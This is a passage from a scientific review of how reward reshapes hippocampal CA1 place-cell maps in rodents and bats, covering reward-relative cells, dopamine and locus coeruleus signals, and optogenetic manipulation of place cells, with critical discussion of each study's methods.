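The cells' activity therefore seems to reflect the mouse's expectation of reward, which makes their quietness when a mouse expected reward in the wrong place puzzling. Gauthier and Tank suggest that this activity may depend on how confident the mouse is, or that the brain has several ways of predicting reward and the hippocampus contributes to only some of them.

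Five other mice alternated between the original track and a shorter one with different walls, where the water came at 229 cm. Most place fields moved to unrelated locations when the track changed, but cells that fired near the water on one track tended to fire near it on the other. Gauthier and Tank argued from this result that a single pool of cells accounts for all the crowding near rewards.

If ordinary place cells produced the crowding, with a different set doing so on each track, the cells crowded around the water on either track would have fields scattered all over the other. If a single pool produced the crowding, its cells would have fields near the water on both tracks, and the fields of all the other cells would be spread evenly. Gauthier and Tank fitted a mixture of these two patterns to 2,168 cells with fields on both tracks. The fit attributed 100 percent of the crowding to a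 single pool, with a lower confidence limit of 99.6 percent.

That calculation leaves out cells with a field on only one track. To include them, Gauthier and Tank assumed that a place cell's chance of having a field on the second track doesn't depend on where its field was on the first. The assumption is reasonable, but it could fail near the reward if place cells there are unusually specific to one track. The experiment with two reward locations has a similar gap. A third of the cells had a field in only one condition, and some of these may need both a particular place and a nearby reward, but the analysis could not identify them.

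### Fields far from the reward

A cell's field could also stay at a fixed distance from the reward without being near it. If a field were 150 cm past the water both before and after the reward moved, Gauthier and Tank would have counted the cell among those that remapped at random. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo looked for such cells in CA1 in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025). Eleven mice ran along a 450 cm virtual track and licked for sugar water in an unmarked zone 50 cm long. Sosa and colleagues moved the zone seven times over two weeks, always after the first 30 laps of a session. They also switched to a new virtual environment at the fourth move.

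An average session yielded 459 place cells. When the reward moved within one environment, about 21 percent of them were track-relative, meaning their fields stayed in place. For the cells whose fields had moved, Sosa and colleagues treated the track as a loop and measured each field's distance from the start of the reward zone before and after the move. At the first move, 42 percent of these cells had fields within 50 cm of their old distance from the reward, and at the last move 56 percent did. If the new fields had been spread evenly around the loop, about 22 percent would have been that close. By a stricter definition, reward-relative cells made up 13.7 percent of place cells at the first move and 19.4 percent at the last.

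Sosa and colleagues then excluded the cells nearest the reward, widening the excluded stretch in steps. By the last reward move, reward-relative remapping exceeded chance along almost the whole track. The reward-relative cells also kept their firing order in 75 of 77 sessions.

Most of these cells do not seem to simply track how far the mouse has run since its last drink. Between laps the mice passed through a gray tunnel for a varying time, and for about 93 percent of the reward-relative cells, the distance run there did not predict changes in where the cell fired on the next lap.

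Sosa and colleagues also trained a decoder to estimate a mouse's distance from the reward, using only laps from before a move. Until the reward moves, a mouse's position on the track also determines its distance from the reward, so the decoder worked on other laps from that period with track-relative cells, reward-relative cells or cells that later remapped in other ways. On laps after the move, it beat chance only with reward-relative cells. This is partly guaranteed, because Sosa and colleagues selected those cells for firing at a similar distance from the reward before and after the move. The more informative result is that the decoder did well from about 105 cm before the start of the reward zone to 153 cm after it.

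Running speed is harder to rule out. Sosa and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each cell's activity from the mouse's position, movements and rewards. The model fitted about a third of the place cells well. Among the reward-relative cells in that group, the best predictor was distance from the reward for 33 percent, running speed for 21 percent, position on the track for 18 percent and receipt of the reward for 14 percent. The activity of many cells classified as reward-relative may therefore depend on several of these factors at once.

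When the reward moved, the reward-relative cells often switched to their new pattern before the mouse changed its behavior. On average, they switched about two laps before licking changed. They switched about four laps before speed changed when the reward had moved back toward the start of the track, but at the same time as speed when it had moved forward. The cells therefore change early enough to guide the mouse, but they may not do so, because a signal from elsewhere in the brain could reach the hippocampus first and affect licking a few laps later.

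Reward-relative fields crowded around the reward, more so as the mice gained experience, while track-relative fields crowded at the ends of the track. Sosa and colleagues agree with Gauthier and Tank that crowding near a reward comes mostly from cells whose fields move with the reward. If this is also true on the cheeseboard, many of the fields that Dupret and colleagues found around one day's wells should have moved to the new wells the next day.

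Both groups also found that the reward signal carries over between environments. When Sosa and colleagues moved the reward and changed the environment at the same time, the share of track-relative cells fell to about 8 percent, but the share of reward-relative cells did not fall.

The two studies disagree about whether the cells form a fixed class. Gauthier and Tank found no cells switching between the two groups. But when Sosa and colleagues followed cells from one reward move to the next, typically two days later, some cells had stopped being reward-relative and others had become reward-relative, including some that had been track-relative. In reward-relative cells with two fields, the fields mostly moved independently, so a single cell can have one field that stays with the track and another that moves with the reward.

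### How a cell can change its reference

Qian, Li and Magee (2025), in *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, found similar groups of cells on a real treadmill and investigated how a cell might move between them. Their mice ran on a 180 cm belt with different textures along its length. After 100 laps, they moved the water reward 90 cm, half the belt's length.

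On a familiar belt, 24 percent of the cells with reliable fields before and after the reward moved were space-referenced, meaning their fields shifted by less than 15 cm. Another 31 percent were goal-referenced, meaning their fields shifted by at least 75 cm. Fields on this loop can shift by at most 90 cm, so random remapping would put about 17 percent of cells in each group. Both groups were larger than that, but some cells in each may have met the cutoff by chance.

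The result was much clearer on an unfamiliar belt, where goal-referenced cells outnumbered space-referenced cells by nearly ten to one. Four more days of training on that belt did not restore the balance, so novelty alone cannot explain the change. Qian and colleagues suggest that mice that have done the same task on two belts learn to rely more on the reward than on the textures.

Qian and colleagues also followed individual cells that had been space-referenced on the familiar belt and still had usable fields the next day. When the mice ran on the same belt again, 37 percent of these cells were still space-referenced and 17 percent had become goal-referenced. When they ran on a new belt, only 17 percent were still space-referenced and 34 percent had become goal-referenced.

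Qian and colleagues then recorded the voltage inside 26 CA1 neurons during a reward move. A place cell's voltage rises in a slow ramp as the animal enters the cell's field. In most of these neurons, part of the ramp stayed in place after the move and part shifted with the reward. The balance between the two parts accounted for 72 percent of the variation in how far the fields initially shifted. A single neuron thus receives both input tied to location and input tied to reward, and a change in their relative strength can change which one its field follows. In some neurons this happened within a single lap, after a long surge of voltage called a plateau potential. The experimenters had created these neurons' fields by injecting current, but the fields shifted in much the same way as those of the imaged cells.

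Some of these goal-referenced cells may respond to distance from the start of a run rather than to the goal. On the familiar belt, the cells clustered just past the reward, where the mouse started running again after its drink. Similar firing sequences appeared when mice stopped and restarted where there was no reward.

Xiao, Lin and Fellous (2020), in *Conjunctive reward–place coding properties of dorsal distal CA1 hippocampus cells*, argue that CA1 cells lie on a continuum from place to reward. Four rats ran freely around a circular arena with eight feeders. They learned that three feeders gave sugar water, then learned a different three, then returned to the first three. Electrodes recorded 584 cells with usable fields. Each cell received a place score for how similar its map stayed from task to task, and a reward score for how well its map matched the feeders in use. By these scores,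 136 were place cells, 70 reward cells and 378 hybrids.

The scoring probably exaggerates the number of hybrids, because a cell that failed the tests for both place cells and reward cells counted as a hybrid, even if its map was just unreliable. To pass as a place cell, a cell needed a higher place score than about 98 percent of simulated reward cells, and the test for reward cells was similar. Better evidence of flexibility comes from 18 cells whose reward scores changed sharply from one task to the next. Eleven switched from place coding to reward coding, and seven switched the other way. These 18 cells were 3 percent of the sample, whereas fewer than 0.2 percent of cells simulated without such transitions changed that much.

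Most of Xiao and colleagues' reward cells fired after the reward arrived, so they may differ from the cells Gauthier and Tank found firing in anticipation. Xiao and colleagues' cells also fired only about once every eight seconds on average, and the team suspects that calcium imaging misses many cells that fire so rarely. That could explain why the team found a larger share of reward cells than Gauthier and Tank did.

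Whether reward appears to have dedicated cells may also depend on where in CA1 researchers record. Jarzebowski and colleagues (2022), in *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus*, used a head-mounted microscope to follow cells for several days while mice learned different reward locations. In dorsal CA1, more place cells became active as the mice approached a reward, but the cells differed from one reward location to another. In intermediate CA1, farther along the length of the hippocampus, the same cells became active as the mice approached several reward locations.

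### Cells that point to the goal

A mouse on a one-way track always faces the same way, so these experiments could not detect cells that signal the direction of a goal. Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, recorded 309 CA1 neurons from three fruit bats as they flew around a room and landed on a perch to eat and rest. Of these neurons, 58 were tuned to the angle between the bat's heading and the direction of the perch, and many of them fired most when the bat was flying straight toward the perch. Of the 58, 26 had no significant place tuning. The firing of 49 neurons, including some of the 58, depended on how far the bat still had to fly before landing.

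In some sessions a curtain kept the bats from seeing, smelling or echolocating the perch. In those sessions 43 of 158 cells were tuned to its direction, so the signal must depend on memory. Sarel and colleagues then moved the perch to the middle of the room. Of the 74 cases of tuning to either goal, 81 percent involved a cell tuned to only one of the two. A change in flight paths could not account for this, because when Sarel and colleagues simulated each cell with its original tuning and the flight paths from the other session, the original tuning still showed up clearly. These cells therefore work differently from Gauthier and Tank's reward-associated cells, which could fire near rewards in more than one place.

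The goal signal can change while place fields hardly move. In Ormond and O'Keefe's first experiment on the honeycomb maze, which is made of hexagonal platforms, 142 of 456 place cells had preferred headings that converged on a point. When the goal moved, these convergence points shifted toward it overall, mainly because some cells lost their points and others gained new ones. Only 28 cells had a point for both goals, and in 64 percent of them the point moved toward the new goal. The place fields of cells with convergence points shifted only slightly, and those of the other place cells showed no such shift. On a one-way track, this kind of change might look like a change in firing rate or not show up at all.

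The order in which place cells fire can also indicate a goal. The hippocampus has a rhythm called theta, which runs at 6 to 12 cycles per second. Within each cycle, place cells fire in a sequence that represents positions sweeping outward from the animal. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) analyzed the honeycomb-maze recordings and found that these sweeps tended to run toward the goal even when the rat was facing or moving another way. The tendency was stronger before correct choices than before mistakes.

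Yu and colleagues also found that cells tuned to goal direction fired no more during goalward sweeps than during other sweeps, so the signal came from the timing of activity across the population. An experimenter who looked only for goal-related cells would miss this signal, and calcium imaging is too slow to resolve it.

### Dedicated cells or a flexible population

Gauthier and Tank describe their reward-associated cells as a dedicated channel, a set of CA1 cells that signals reward in every environment, although only some of them are active in each, and that place cells never join. Sosa and colleagues think that a population of cells carries the reward signal and that cells keep joining and leaving it.

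The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments cover different lengths of time. Gauthier and Tank compared cells within a session, in blocks that averaged about eight minutes. Sosa et al. and Qian et al. compared cells across days. Xiao et al. found changes within a session, but their sessions lasted several hours. A cell could belong to the reward group throughout one of Gauthier and Tank's sessions and, a few days later, respond only to the track.

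Gauthier and Tank may also have been looking at the most stable cells in a larger group. They defined reward-associated cells by how close they fired to the reward, and Sosa and colleagues found that reward-relative cells firing close to the reward were more likely to keep that property from day to day. Or the cells may differ by location, since Gauthier and Tank imaged within about a millimeter of the border between CA1 and the subiculum. But Xiao and colleagues recorded from the same end of CA1 and still found cells that changed.

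For dorsal CA1, the evidence favors a flexible population. Three research groups saw cells switch between place and reward coding, and Qian and colleagues' voltage recordings provide a mechanism. The best candidates for a dedicated pool are the intermediate CA1 cells that Jarzebowski and colleagues followed. To confirm that they are dedicated, an experimenter would need to show that the same cells keep firing near the reward for weeks, across several environments and kinds of reward.

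The dispute matters to anyone who wants to change only the place code or only the reward code. If the reward cells are a dedicated pool, an experimenter could identify them on one track and silence them on any other without affecting the place cells, or alter the place cells without affecting the reward signal.

If the population is flexible, the experimenter's list of cells soon goes out of date. Suppose the experimenter labels the space-referenced cells on a familiar belt on Monday and silences them on a new belt on Tuesday, hoping to disrupt only the spatial map. By Qian and colleagues' figures, among the labeled cells with usable fields, goal-referenced cells would by then outnumber space-referenced ones by about two to one.

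Even an up-to-date list of cells would not be enough, because many cells receive both kinds of input and silencing them removes both. The experimenter would have to alter particular connections or spread the change across many cells, as with the signals *p* and *g* earlier. The goal signals in headings and theta sweeps are a problem under either view, because they could remain even if every reward-associated cell were removed.

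Changing the reward code also might not change what the animal wants. Gauthier and Tank, Sosa and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues moved the reward but did not vary how much of it the mice received. The cells they recorded may therefore represent a belief about where the water is and nothing about how much it is worth. To test whether the cells also represent value, an experimenter could leave the reward where it is and make it smaller, or let the mouse drink its fill before the session.

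## When reward becomes expected, is withheld or is signalled artificially

In most of the experiments described so far, the reward moved. Other experiments keep the reward in one place for weeks, until the animal knows exactly when to expect it, or stop delivering it. Still others leave the reward unchanged and imitate or block the brain signals that normally accompany it. These designs help to identify what drives the reorganization of the map and how long it lasts.

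### Weeks with the same reward

In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imaged CA1 in seven mice with head-mounted microscopes, over 13 to 53 daily sessions each. The mice were in a small box with a touchscreen at one end and a strawberry milkshake dispenser at the other. A white square appeared on the left or right of the screen, and the mouse touched it with its nose. After a delay, squares appeared on both sides, and the mouse earned milkshake by touching the one on the side opposite the first. Whenever a mouse became good at this, the experimenters lengthened the delay, from two seconds to four and then to six. Accuracy therefore did not simply rise with the number of sessions, so Yaghoubi and colleagues could estimate the influence of each separately.

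On average, 8.5 percent of the cells fired reliably while the mouse drank. These reward cells differ somewhat from Gauthier and Tank's reward-associated cells, because each fired at a particular moment of drinking, and different cells fired depending on the side of the screen the mouse had come from. Over the sessions, their share of the population fell, and a decoder using the whole population became less accurate at detecting when the mouse was drinking. In one mouse, the decoder's accuracy had a correlation of −0.83 with session number but only −0.13 with task performance, and the other mice showed a similar pattern. Meanwhile, the population carried more and more information about two earlier moments, the touch on the screen and the run to the port.

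Yaghoubi and colleagues tracked 1,814 cells across sessions, including 225 reward cells. Of the reward cells, 47 (21 percent) gradually shifted their firing earlier, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, and 28 of those 47 ended up firing at the screen or on the way to the port. Shifts to later firing were no more common than expected by chance. Place fields drift from day to day anyway, but random drift should shift about as many cells later as earlier. Most reward cells did not shift detectably, though, and many cells of every kind fired less strongly as the weeks passed. The decline in reward coding therefore seems to combine some cells shifting their firing to before the reward with others firing less strongly.

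Dopamine neurons in the midbrain change in a similar way during training, responding first to a reward and later to whatever predicts it. Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced the backward shift in a model that adjusts place fields using temporal-difference error. Prediction could still be responsible even though the decline followed the number of sessions much more closely than accuracy. A more accurate mouse gets milkshake on more of its trials, but a wrong choice brought a penalty instead, so a mouse running to the port could probably tell that milkshake was coming, however many mistakes it had made that day. A more serious limitation is that the mice had one session per day, so practice and the passage of time went together. Testing mice with a long break between sessions would help to separate them.

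Sosa and colleagues found instead that crowding around the reward increased with experience. The results may differ because Sosa's group moved the reward seven times in two weeks, while the milkshake port never moved. Yaghoubi and colleagues also saw fields crowding around the port in their early recordings. Crowding may be a stage of learning that fades slowly once the animal has nothing more to learn about the reward, and starts again each time the reward moves.

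One result may reflect the reward's value as well as its location. The mice also received a smaller reward during the delay, and the cells active on the way to the port responded differently on those runs than on runs to the main reward. However, the two kinds of run came at different points in the trial, so the cells may have been responding to the stage of the task rather than to reward size. Duvelle and colleagues found no such effect of reward size in rats.

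### When the water stops

In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) had mice run along a 2-meter virtual track for a drop of water at the end. After ten minutes they stopped the water without warning, and ten minutes later they restored it. Well-trained mice lick just before they reach the water, and they kept licking there for the first few laps without it. The researchers treated this licking as a sign that a mouse still expected the reward, and the end of the licking as a sign that the mouse had stopped expecting it.

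A decoder trained on CA1 activity from the early rewarded laps estimated each mouse's position on later laps. In twelve mice, its estimates accounted for 95 percent of the variation in position on rewarded laps, 90 percent on unrewarded laps when the mice still licked, and 65 percent once they stopped licking. The map thus changed when the mice stopped expecting water, several laps after the water was removed. Errors increased along the whole track, including places far from the reward.

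Krishnan and colleagues tracked individual fields in three mice that had enough attentive laps in every condition. Before the water stopped, these mice had 605 place fields, concentrated near the reward. After the mice stopped licking, 222 of the fields stayed where they were, 134 moved and 249 disappeared. Of the lost fields, 104 (42 percent) were on the last quarter of the track, which is unsurprising because there were more fields there to lose. But 296 new fields formed and spread almost evenly along the track, so the crowding vanished while the total number of fields stayed about the same.

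When the water returned, fields crowded near the reward again, but in a partly different set of cells. Of the 104 fields lost near the reward, 61 reappeared. Another 140 fields formed for the first time, and 67 of these were on the last quarter of the track. Mice that kept getting water for a similar number of laps did not show these changes.

This partial replacement is hard to reconcile with Gauthier and Tank's finding that a single pool of reward-associated cells accounts for all the crowding. Krishnan and colleagues identified cells that fired at the reward in two virtual environments, as cells in that pool should, and found that they did not explain the crowding. These cells also changed their activity when the mice stopped expecting water. The track may partly explain the difference. Krishnan and colleagues kept the water at the end of the track, where other researchers have found crowding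 of track-relative fields even without a reward. However, that kind of crowding should not disappear when the mouse stops expecting water.

A mouse that has given up on water may also stop paying attention to the track. Krishnan and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Mice normally slowed down toward the end of the track, and they still did on 170 of the 244 laps after they gave up on the water, perhaps because the virtual end wall brought a short pause. They did not slow down in complete darkness. The decoder's score was again 65 percent on the laps with slowing and 31 percent on the others. In five mice, the researchers also measured the pupil, which widens with arousal, and selected laps on which it changed as it had when there was water. The decoder did poorly on those laps too. Inattention therefore makes the map worse but is unlikely to explain the whole change, although Krishnan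 and colleagues accept that the mice may have been less engaged in ways that neither measure detected.

Krishnan and colleagues see their results as evidence against a map that is independent of reward expectation, like the one Duvelle and colleagues proposed, but the two experiments are easier to reconcile than this suggests. When one of Duvelle's goal zones stopped providing food, the other still did, so the arena as a whole remained rewarding. On Krishnan's track, no reward remained. The hippocampus might ignore differences in reward between two places but still distinguish an environment that has rewards from one that has none. That would also explain why the map changed along the whole track.

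It is also unclear whether the map responded to value at all. By the time a mouse stopped licking, it had learned that there was no water at the end of the track, which changed its belief about the world and also made every place along the track less valuable. Letting the mouse drink its fill beforehand would lower the value without changing the belief.

### A signal that rises toward the reward

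Dopamine is a plausible link between reward and the map. Many of the brain's dopamine neurons are in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region, and some send fibers into CA1. Krishnan and colleagues imaged these fibers. In six mice, seven fibers became steadily more active as the mouse ran toward the water, peaked just before it and quickly returned to their resting level. Two others had different patterns, one of them related to running speed.

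This ramp depends on learning. On a new virtual track, the fibers at first responded mostly to the water, and a ramp began to appear only near the end of the session. When the water stopped on the familiar track, a measure of the ramp's size fell to 57 percent of its original level while the mice were still licking, and to 24 percent after they stopped. It recovered when the water returned. So the ramp had shrunk by almost half before the map changed much. If the ramp helps to keep the map stable, either a weaker ramp is enough or the map takes several laps to respond.

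These recordings cannot establish which signal depends on the other. The VTA needs information about the animal's position to signal how near the reward is, and it may get this information from the hippocampus. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the two regions form a loop. A change in the mouse's behavior could also affect both signals.

Krishnan and colleagues therefore silenced the dopamine neurons. They made the neurons produce an artificial receptor that quiets them in response to a particular drug, then gave the mice that drug while water was still available. Afterward, place fields all along the track matched their earlier positions less well and were less reliable from lap to lap. Reliability fell from 0.48 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect consistency. In the same group, it fell from 0.41 to 0.29 when the mice stopped expecting water. The crowding near the reward also seemed to weaken,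 but the evidence was borderline (P = 0.06).

The drug also slowed the mice by almost 40 percent. In untreated sessions, maps were slightly different on slower laps, so speed probably contributed to the change in the maps. It cannot explain the whole change, because mice without the artificial receptor also slowed after receiving one of the drugs, and their maps did not change in the same way.

The silenced mice kept licking in anticipation of the water, so the intervention degraded the map but left at least one sign of reward-seeking intact. However, a mouse hardly needs a good map to lick at the end of a one-way track, so this result provides little evidence about tasks that require navigation.

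Krishnan and colleagues silenced the VTA's dopamine neurons as a whole, so the effect on CA1 could have come through another region. Two experiments suggest that dopamine acts in the hippocampus itself. Retailleau and Morris (2018), in *Spatial Rule Learning and Corresponding CA1 Place Cell Reorientation*, found that how CA1 place cells reorient as an animal learns a spatial rule depends on local dopamine release. In *Optogenetic activation of the ventral tegmental area-hippocampal pathway facilitates rapid adaptation*, stimulating the VTA's dopamine fibers inside CA1 helped mice adapt more quickly to a new reward location.

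### Moving fields with light

If dopamine signals the location of reward to the hippocampus, releasing it at an arbitrary spot should draw place fields toward that spot. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* (Mamad, Stumpp and colleagues, 2017) tested this with optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then excite or silence them through an optical fiber. Rats chased food pellets around an open arena, so no location was a regular goal. The experimenters delivered light to dopamine fibers in CA1 when the rat crossed a strip of floor beside a cell's place field.

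The fields moved toward the strip. In a version where the light went to the VTA instead, field centers had moved about 7 cm by the next day, compared with 2.5 cm in control rats whose neurons did not respond to light. The experimenters measured this with the light off, so the change outlasted the stimulation. But the result came from only 17 cells in three rats, and the analysis treated the cells as independent even though several came from the same animal.

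This design supports a causal claim that recordings of natural rewards cannot. A natural reward brings a taste, a pause and a new reason to approach the place, any of which might move a field. Here the experimenters chose the location, and food was no more plentiful there than elsewhere. But stimulating dopamine neurons can itself be rewarding, so the rats may have started to approach the strip differently, which could have contributed to the shift. The result is good evidence that activating the dopamine system at a place can draw fields toward it, but weaker evidence that dopamine does this by acting directly on place cells.

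Mamad and colleagues also did the reverse, silencing VTA dopamine neurons whenever a rat was in the south-west half of a rectangular track. The rats came to avoid that half. At first they passed through the south-west corner 95 times for every 100 passes through the north-east corner, but this fell to 79 after one session and 74 after two. In recordings from 51 place cells in six rats, the overall distribution of firing also shifted away from the south-west half, although the shift was statistically reliable only after the second session. Seven control rats showed no such shift.

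Silencing dopamine neurons in the VTA could have altered the map and, separately, made the rats avoid that half of the track, because these neurons also project to the nucleus accumbens and other regions that influence what an animal approaches. The shift in the map was also only weakly related to the change in preference (r = −0.24), accounting for about 6 percent of the variation. The experiment therefore supports dependence in learning, because a reward signal altered the map, but it does not demonstrate coupled effects.

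Another experiment by the same team suggests that the distribution of place fields follows an animal's preference even when the rewards are equal. Twenty rats learned to find food in one corner of a maze and then explored an adjoining section with food in both corners. Ten preferred the corner that matched the shape of the route they had learned, and the other ten showed no clear preference. All 304 recorded place cells remapped in the new section, but the cells that had fired on the rewarded route tended to have their new fields on the side that the rat preferred. Preference was strongly correlated with the distribution of these cells' firing (r = −0.92; the sign depends on how the two measures were defined). The firing measure corrected for time spent in each place, but the rats chose their own paths, so this is only a correlation.

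### The locus coeruleus and surprise

A second source of dopamine is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brain stem that also releases noradrenaline and is closely linked to arousal. Kaufman, Geiller and Losonczy (2020), in *A Role for the Locus Coeruleus in Hippocampal CA1 Place Cell Reorganization*, found that its fibers in CA1 become active near a reward that has just moved but not near a familiar one. When they stimulated the fibers at a familiar reward, imitating the natural signal, place cells reorganized around that reward. When they inhibited the fibers after moving a reward, fewer place fields gathered at the new location.

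Stimulation without a reward did not produce crowding. The locus coeruleus therefore seems to make the map easier to change without determining how it changes. That fits Kaufman and colleagues' conclusion that it acts together with other factors. Mamad and colleagues did move fields toward a place with no special reward, but they stimulated a different region, and their rats were finding pellets throughout the arena. Some reward may have to be available for either signal to work.

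If the locus coeruleus responds to a moved reward because the move is surprising, then surprise, rather than reward itself, may allow the map to change. Unexpected events do affect place cells. In experiments reported in *The cognitive nuances of surprising events*, a new reward in a corridor altered the firing of some CA1 cells along the corridor's whole length and shifted the fields of others. When a researcher moves a reward and then finds a new map, the move has also surprised the animal and may have made it more alert.

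Surprise explains some of the other results less well. On Krishnan's track, the most surprising moment was probably the first lap without water, but the map stayed stable for several more laps. In Yaghoubi's mice, growing familiarity could explain why cells responded less to the milkshake, but it would not by itself make a cell fire earlier and earlier in the trial. Mamad and colleagues' stimulation is harder to judge, since an unexpected burst of dopamine might act as a surprise as well as a reward. One way to compare the two would be to stimulate the same fibers at one place and play the rat an unexpected but unrewarding sound at another.

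### Where the reward information might come from

Making the map easier to change is of little use unless CA1 also receives information about where the animal is relative to the reward. The lateral entorhinal cortex, one of the main inputs to the hippocampus, may supply this information. In *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2024) found that separate groups of cells there fired as a mouse approached a reward, drank it and left.

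In the 2023 preprint of this work, nearly half the cells with a clear preference for part of a virtual track fired within 40 cm of the reward, although nothing on the track marked its location. When the experimenters moved the water, cells that had fired before it were 2.7 times as likely as chance to fire before it at the new location, and cells that had fired after it were 2.4 times as likely as chance to fire after it. The cells for drinking and leaving switched to the new location on the first lap with the new reward, before the mouse could have learned where to expect it. Some CA1 cells followed the reward and others kept firing in the same place, as would be expected if CA1 combined this input with more purely spatial information from the neighboring medial entorhinal cortex.

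Issa and colleagues then silenced the lateral entorhinal cortex with light. The mice still slowed down and licked in the right place when they knew where the water was, but they took longer to adapt when it moved. The region therefore contributes to learning a new reward location but is not needed to act on a familiar one, at least on a simple track. Issa and colleagues did not record CA1 during the silencing, so they could not test whether CA1's reward coding depends on this input. The approach cells also became active at about the time the mouse slowed down, so it is unclear how much their activity reflects anticipation and how much it reflects movement.

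Soma, Ohara and colleagues (2023), in *Rat hippocampal CA1 region represents learning-related action and reward events*, recorded from CA1 and the lateral entorhinal cortex in rats that earned sweetened water by releasing one of two pedals. CA1 responded to the action and the reward almost immediately, before the lateral entorhinal cortex did, so it cannot have received those responses from there. The lateral entorhinal cortex could still be a source of anticipation during navigation, because its approach cells fire well before the reward arrives, but CA1 probably has other sources as well.

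The anatomy also makes Krishnan and colleagues' silencing experiment harder to interpret. One layer of the lateral entorhinal cortex receives unusually many dopamine fibers from the VTA, and cells in that layer project toward CA3. Silencing the VTA could therefore have disturbed the map by changing the signals the entorhinal cortex sends to the hippocampus, even if the dopamine fibers in CA1 had no effect.

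### The same map at different stages of training

It is therefore risky to describe an animal's map as tied to reward, or free of it, without saying when it was recorded. Even when the reward stays put, the cells that fire at it change. One in eight of the reward cells that Yaghoubi and colleagues followed ended up firing at the screen or on the run to the port, so silencing those cells late in training could interfere with the mouse's representation of its choice. The decline in the number of reward cells would not mean that the map had become unrelated to reward, because activity at the screen may now help to predict it. Some of the growth in screen coding could equally reflect better knowledge of the task, since it also tracked accuracy.

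On Krishnan's track, the relation between map and reward changed within a few minutes, and only 51 percent of the original fields were in place after the water was restored. Two maps of the same track under the same reward can therefore differ because of what happened in between. Anyone editing an artificial network that is still learning has reason to expect a similar problem, and to repeat any test for coupled effects on the version that will be used.

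The stage of training may explain part of the disagreement over crowding. If crowding fades once a goal is thoroughly familiar, it should be missing in Duvelle's rats, which trained for weeks with the same two goals, and present in Dupret's, which had new wells every day. Hollup's well-trained rats and Pfeiffer's rats, which had a new goal each day, do not fit this pattern. Recording place cells from the first day of training on Duvelle's task would show whether their fields crowd around the goals at first and then disperse.

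## Activating place cells and changing what a remembered place is associated with

Krishnan's and Mamad's teams changed signals that reach the hippocampus and then examined the map. Other researchers have switched hippocampal cells on or off directly, or tied a reward to one cell's spikes, and then observed the animal's behavior. Of the animal experiments, these come closest to editing a belief. Afterward, the animal might believe it is somewhere else, seek something different, or both.

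### Fifteen cells on a virtual track

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a 2-meter virtual track and stop in a reward zone near the end. A mouse had to wait there for three seconds and lick at least three times to get sugar water. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone, or ran into the end wall, the trial ended and the screen went white for at least ten seconds. Trained mice succeeded on 61 percent of trials.

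The experimenters combined calcium imaging with optogenetics in CA1, so they could film about 600 cells, find the roughly 140 with place fields, and activate chosen ones with a laser later in the same session. Depending on the day, they chose cells with fields in the reward zone, cells with fields near the start, or cells with no place field. The laser activated the chosen cells for about a second whenever the mouse reached 105 cm, roughly midway between the two zones.

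When the laser activated reward-zone cells 55 cm before the reward zone, the mice licked more there. Only about 15 of the targeted cells responded in an average session, and licking increased more in sessions when more of them responded. Activating start-zone cells did not increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of cells without place fields, so extra activity alone cannot explain the effect.

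The mouse may have licked because it believed it was in the reward zone, or because it received a signal that water was coming, with no change in its sense of position. Activating the start-zone cells helps to distinguish these explanations. Water never came at the start, so those cells should not signal that it is coming. But if place cells provide a mouse's sense of position, activating start-zone cells halfway along the track should make the mouse believe it is farther back than it is and run too far.

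The mice overshot the reward zone more often than in sessions where the laser stimulated reward-zone cells, and spent more time beyond it than they had before the stimulation. In the sessions where overshooting increased, they also licked much less in the zone on the trials when they overshot. The error persisted after the laser had stopped, even though the scenery showed the mice where they were. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the mice were partly keeping track of how far they had run, and that the laser lowered this estimate.

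Robinson and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that activating place cells can change where a mouse thinks it is, but it is less conclusive about the reward-zone cells. They estimate that only one or two of the cells they activated in a session were reward-associated cells of the kind Gauthier and Tank described. The number of reward-related cells of any kind was probably higher, since the reward-relative cells that Sosa's group later found were much more common. Because the water on Robinson's track never moved, we can't tell which of the stimulated cells would have shifted their firing locations with it.

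The same doubt applies to the start-zone cells, because reward-relative fields can lie almost anywhere on a track. A cell that fires near the start might signal that the water is still more than a meter away, and activating it would also make the mouse run too far. An experimenter could resolve this by moving the water first and then activating only the cells whose fields stayed in place.

Either way, the mouse's belief changed. A mouse that wrongly expects water at 105 cm still wants water, and neither the licking nor the overshooting suggests otherwise. One later effect is harder to classify. After the sessions in which the laser activated reward-zone cells, the mice licked less in the real reward zone, even with the laser off. They might have become less sure where the zone was, or more cautious after failing trials by licking too early. A weaker desire for water would also reduce licking,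 and the experiment did not test for one.

The stimulation also altered the map. Place fields had been concentrated around the reward zone, but afterward their distribution peaked near the middle of the track. Cells that had not responded to the laser remapped as much as those that had. Across all sessions, licking in the reward zone fell more when the peak moved farther from it, although this accounted for only 12 percent of the variation. While the laser was activating place cells, some other place cells became less active, which may help explain how activating 15 cells could mislead a mouse when many others were encoding its true position.

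Activating even a single cell can change its place field. In experiments reported in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, researchers used light to activate individual CA1 cells at one spot on a virtual track, and this engaged the process by which cells acquire place fields. An intervention meant to mislead the animal for a second may therefore cause a lasting change.

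### The same water under a different rule

In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) avoided confounding place with reward by offering the same reward in two contexts. Mice ran up the stem of a virtual T-maze and turned left or right for water. A visual guide appeared at one end of the crossbar. In one context the water was on the same side as the guide, and in the other on the opposite side. Cues along the first half of the stem identified the context, and the mouse had to remember it through the second half.

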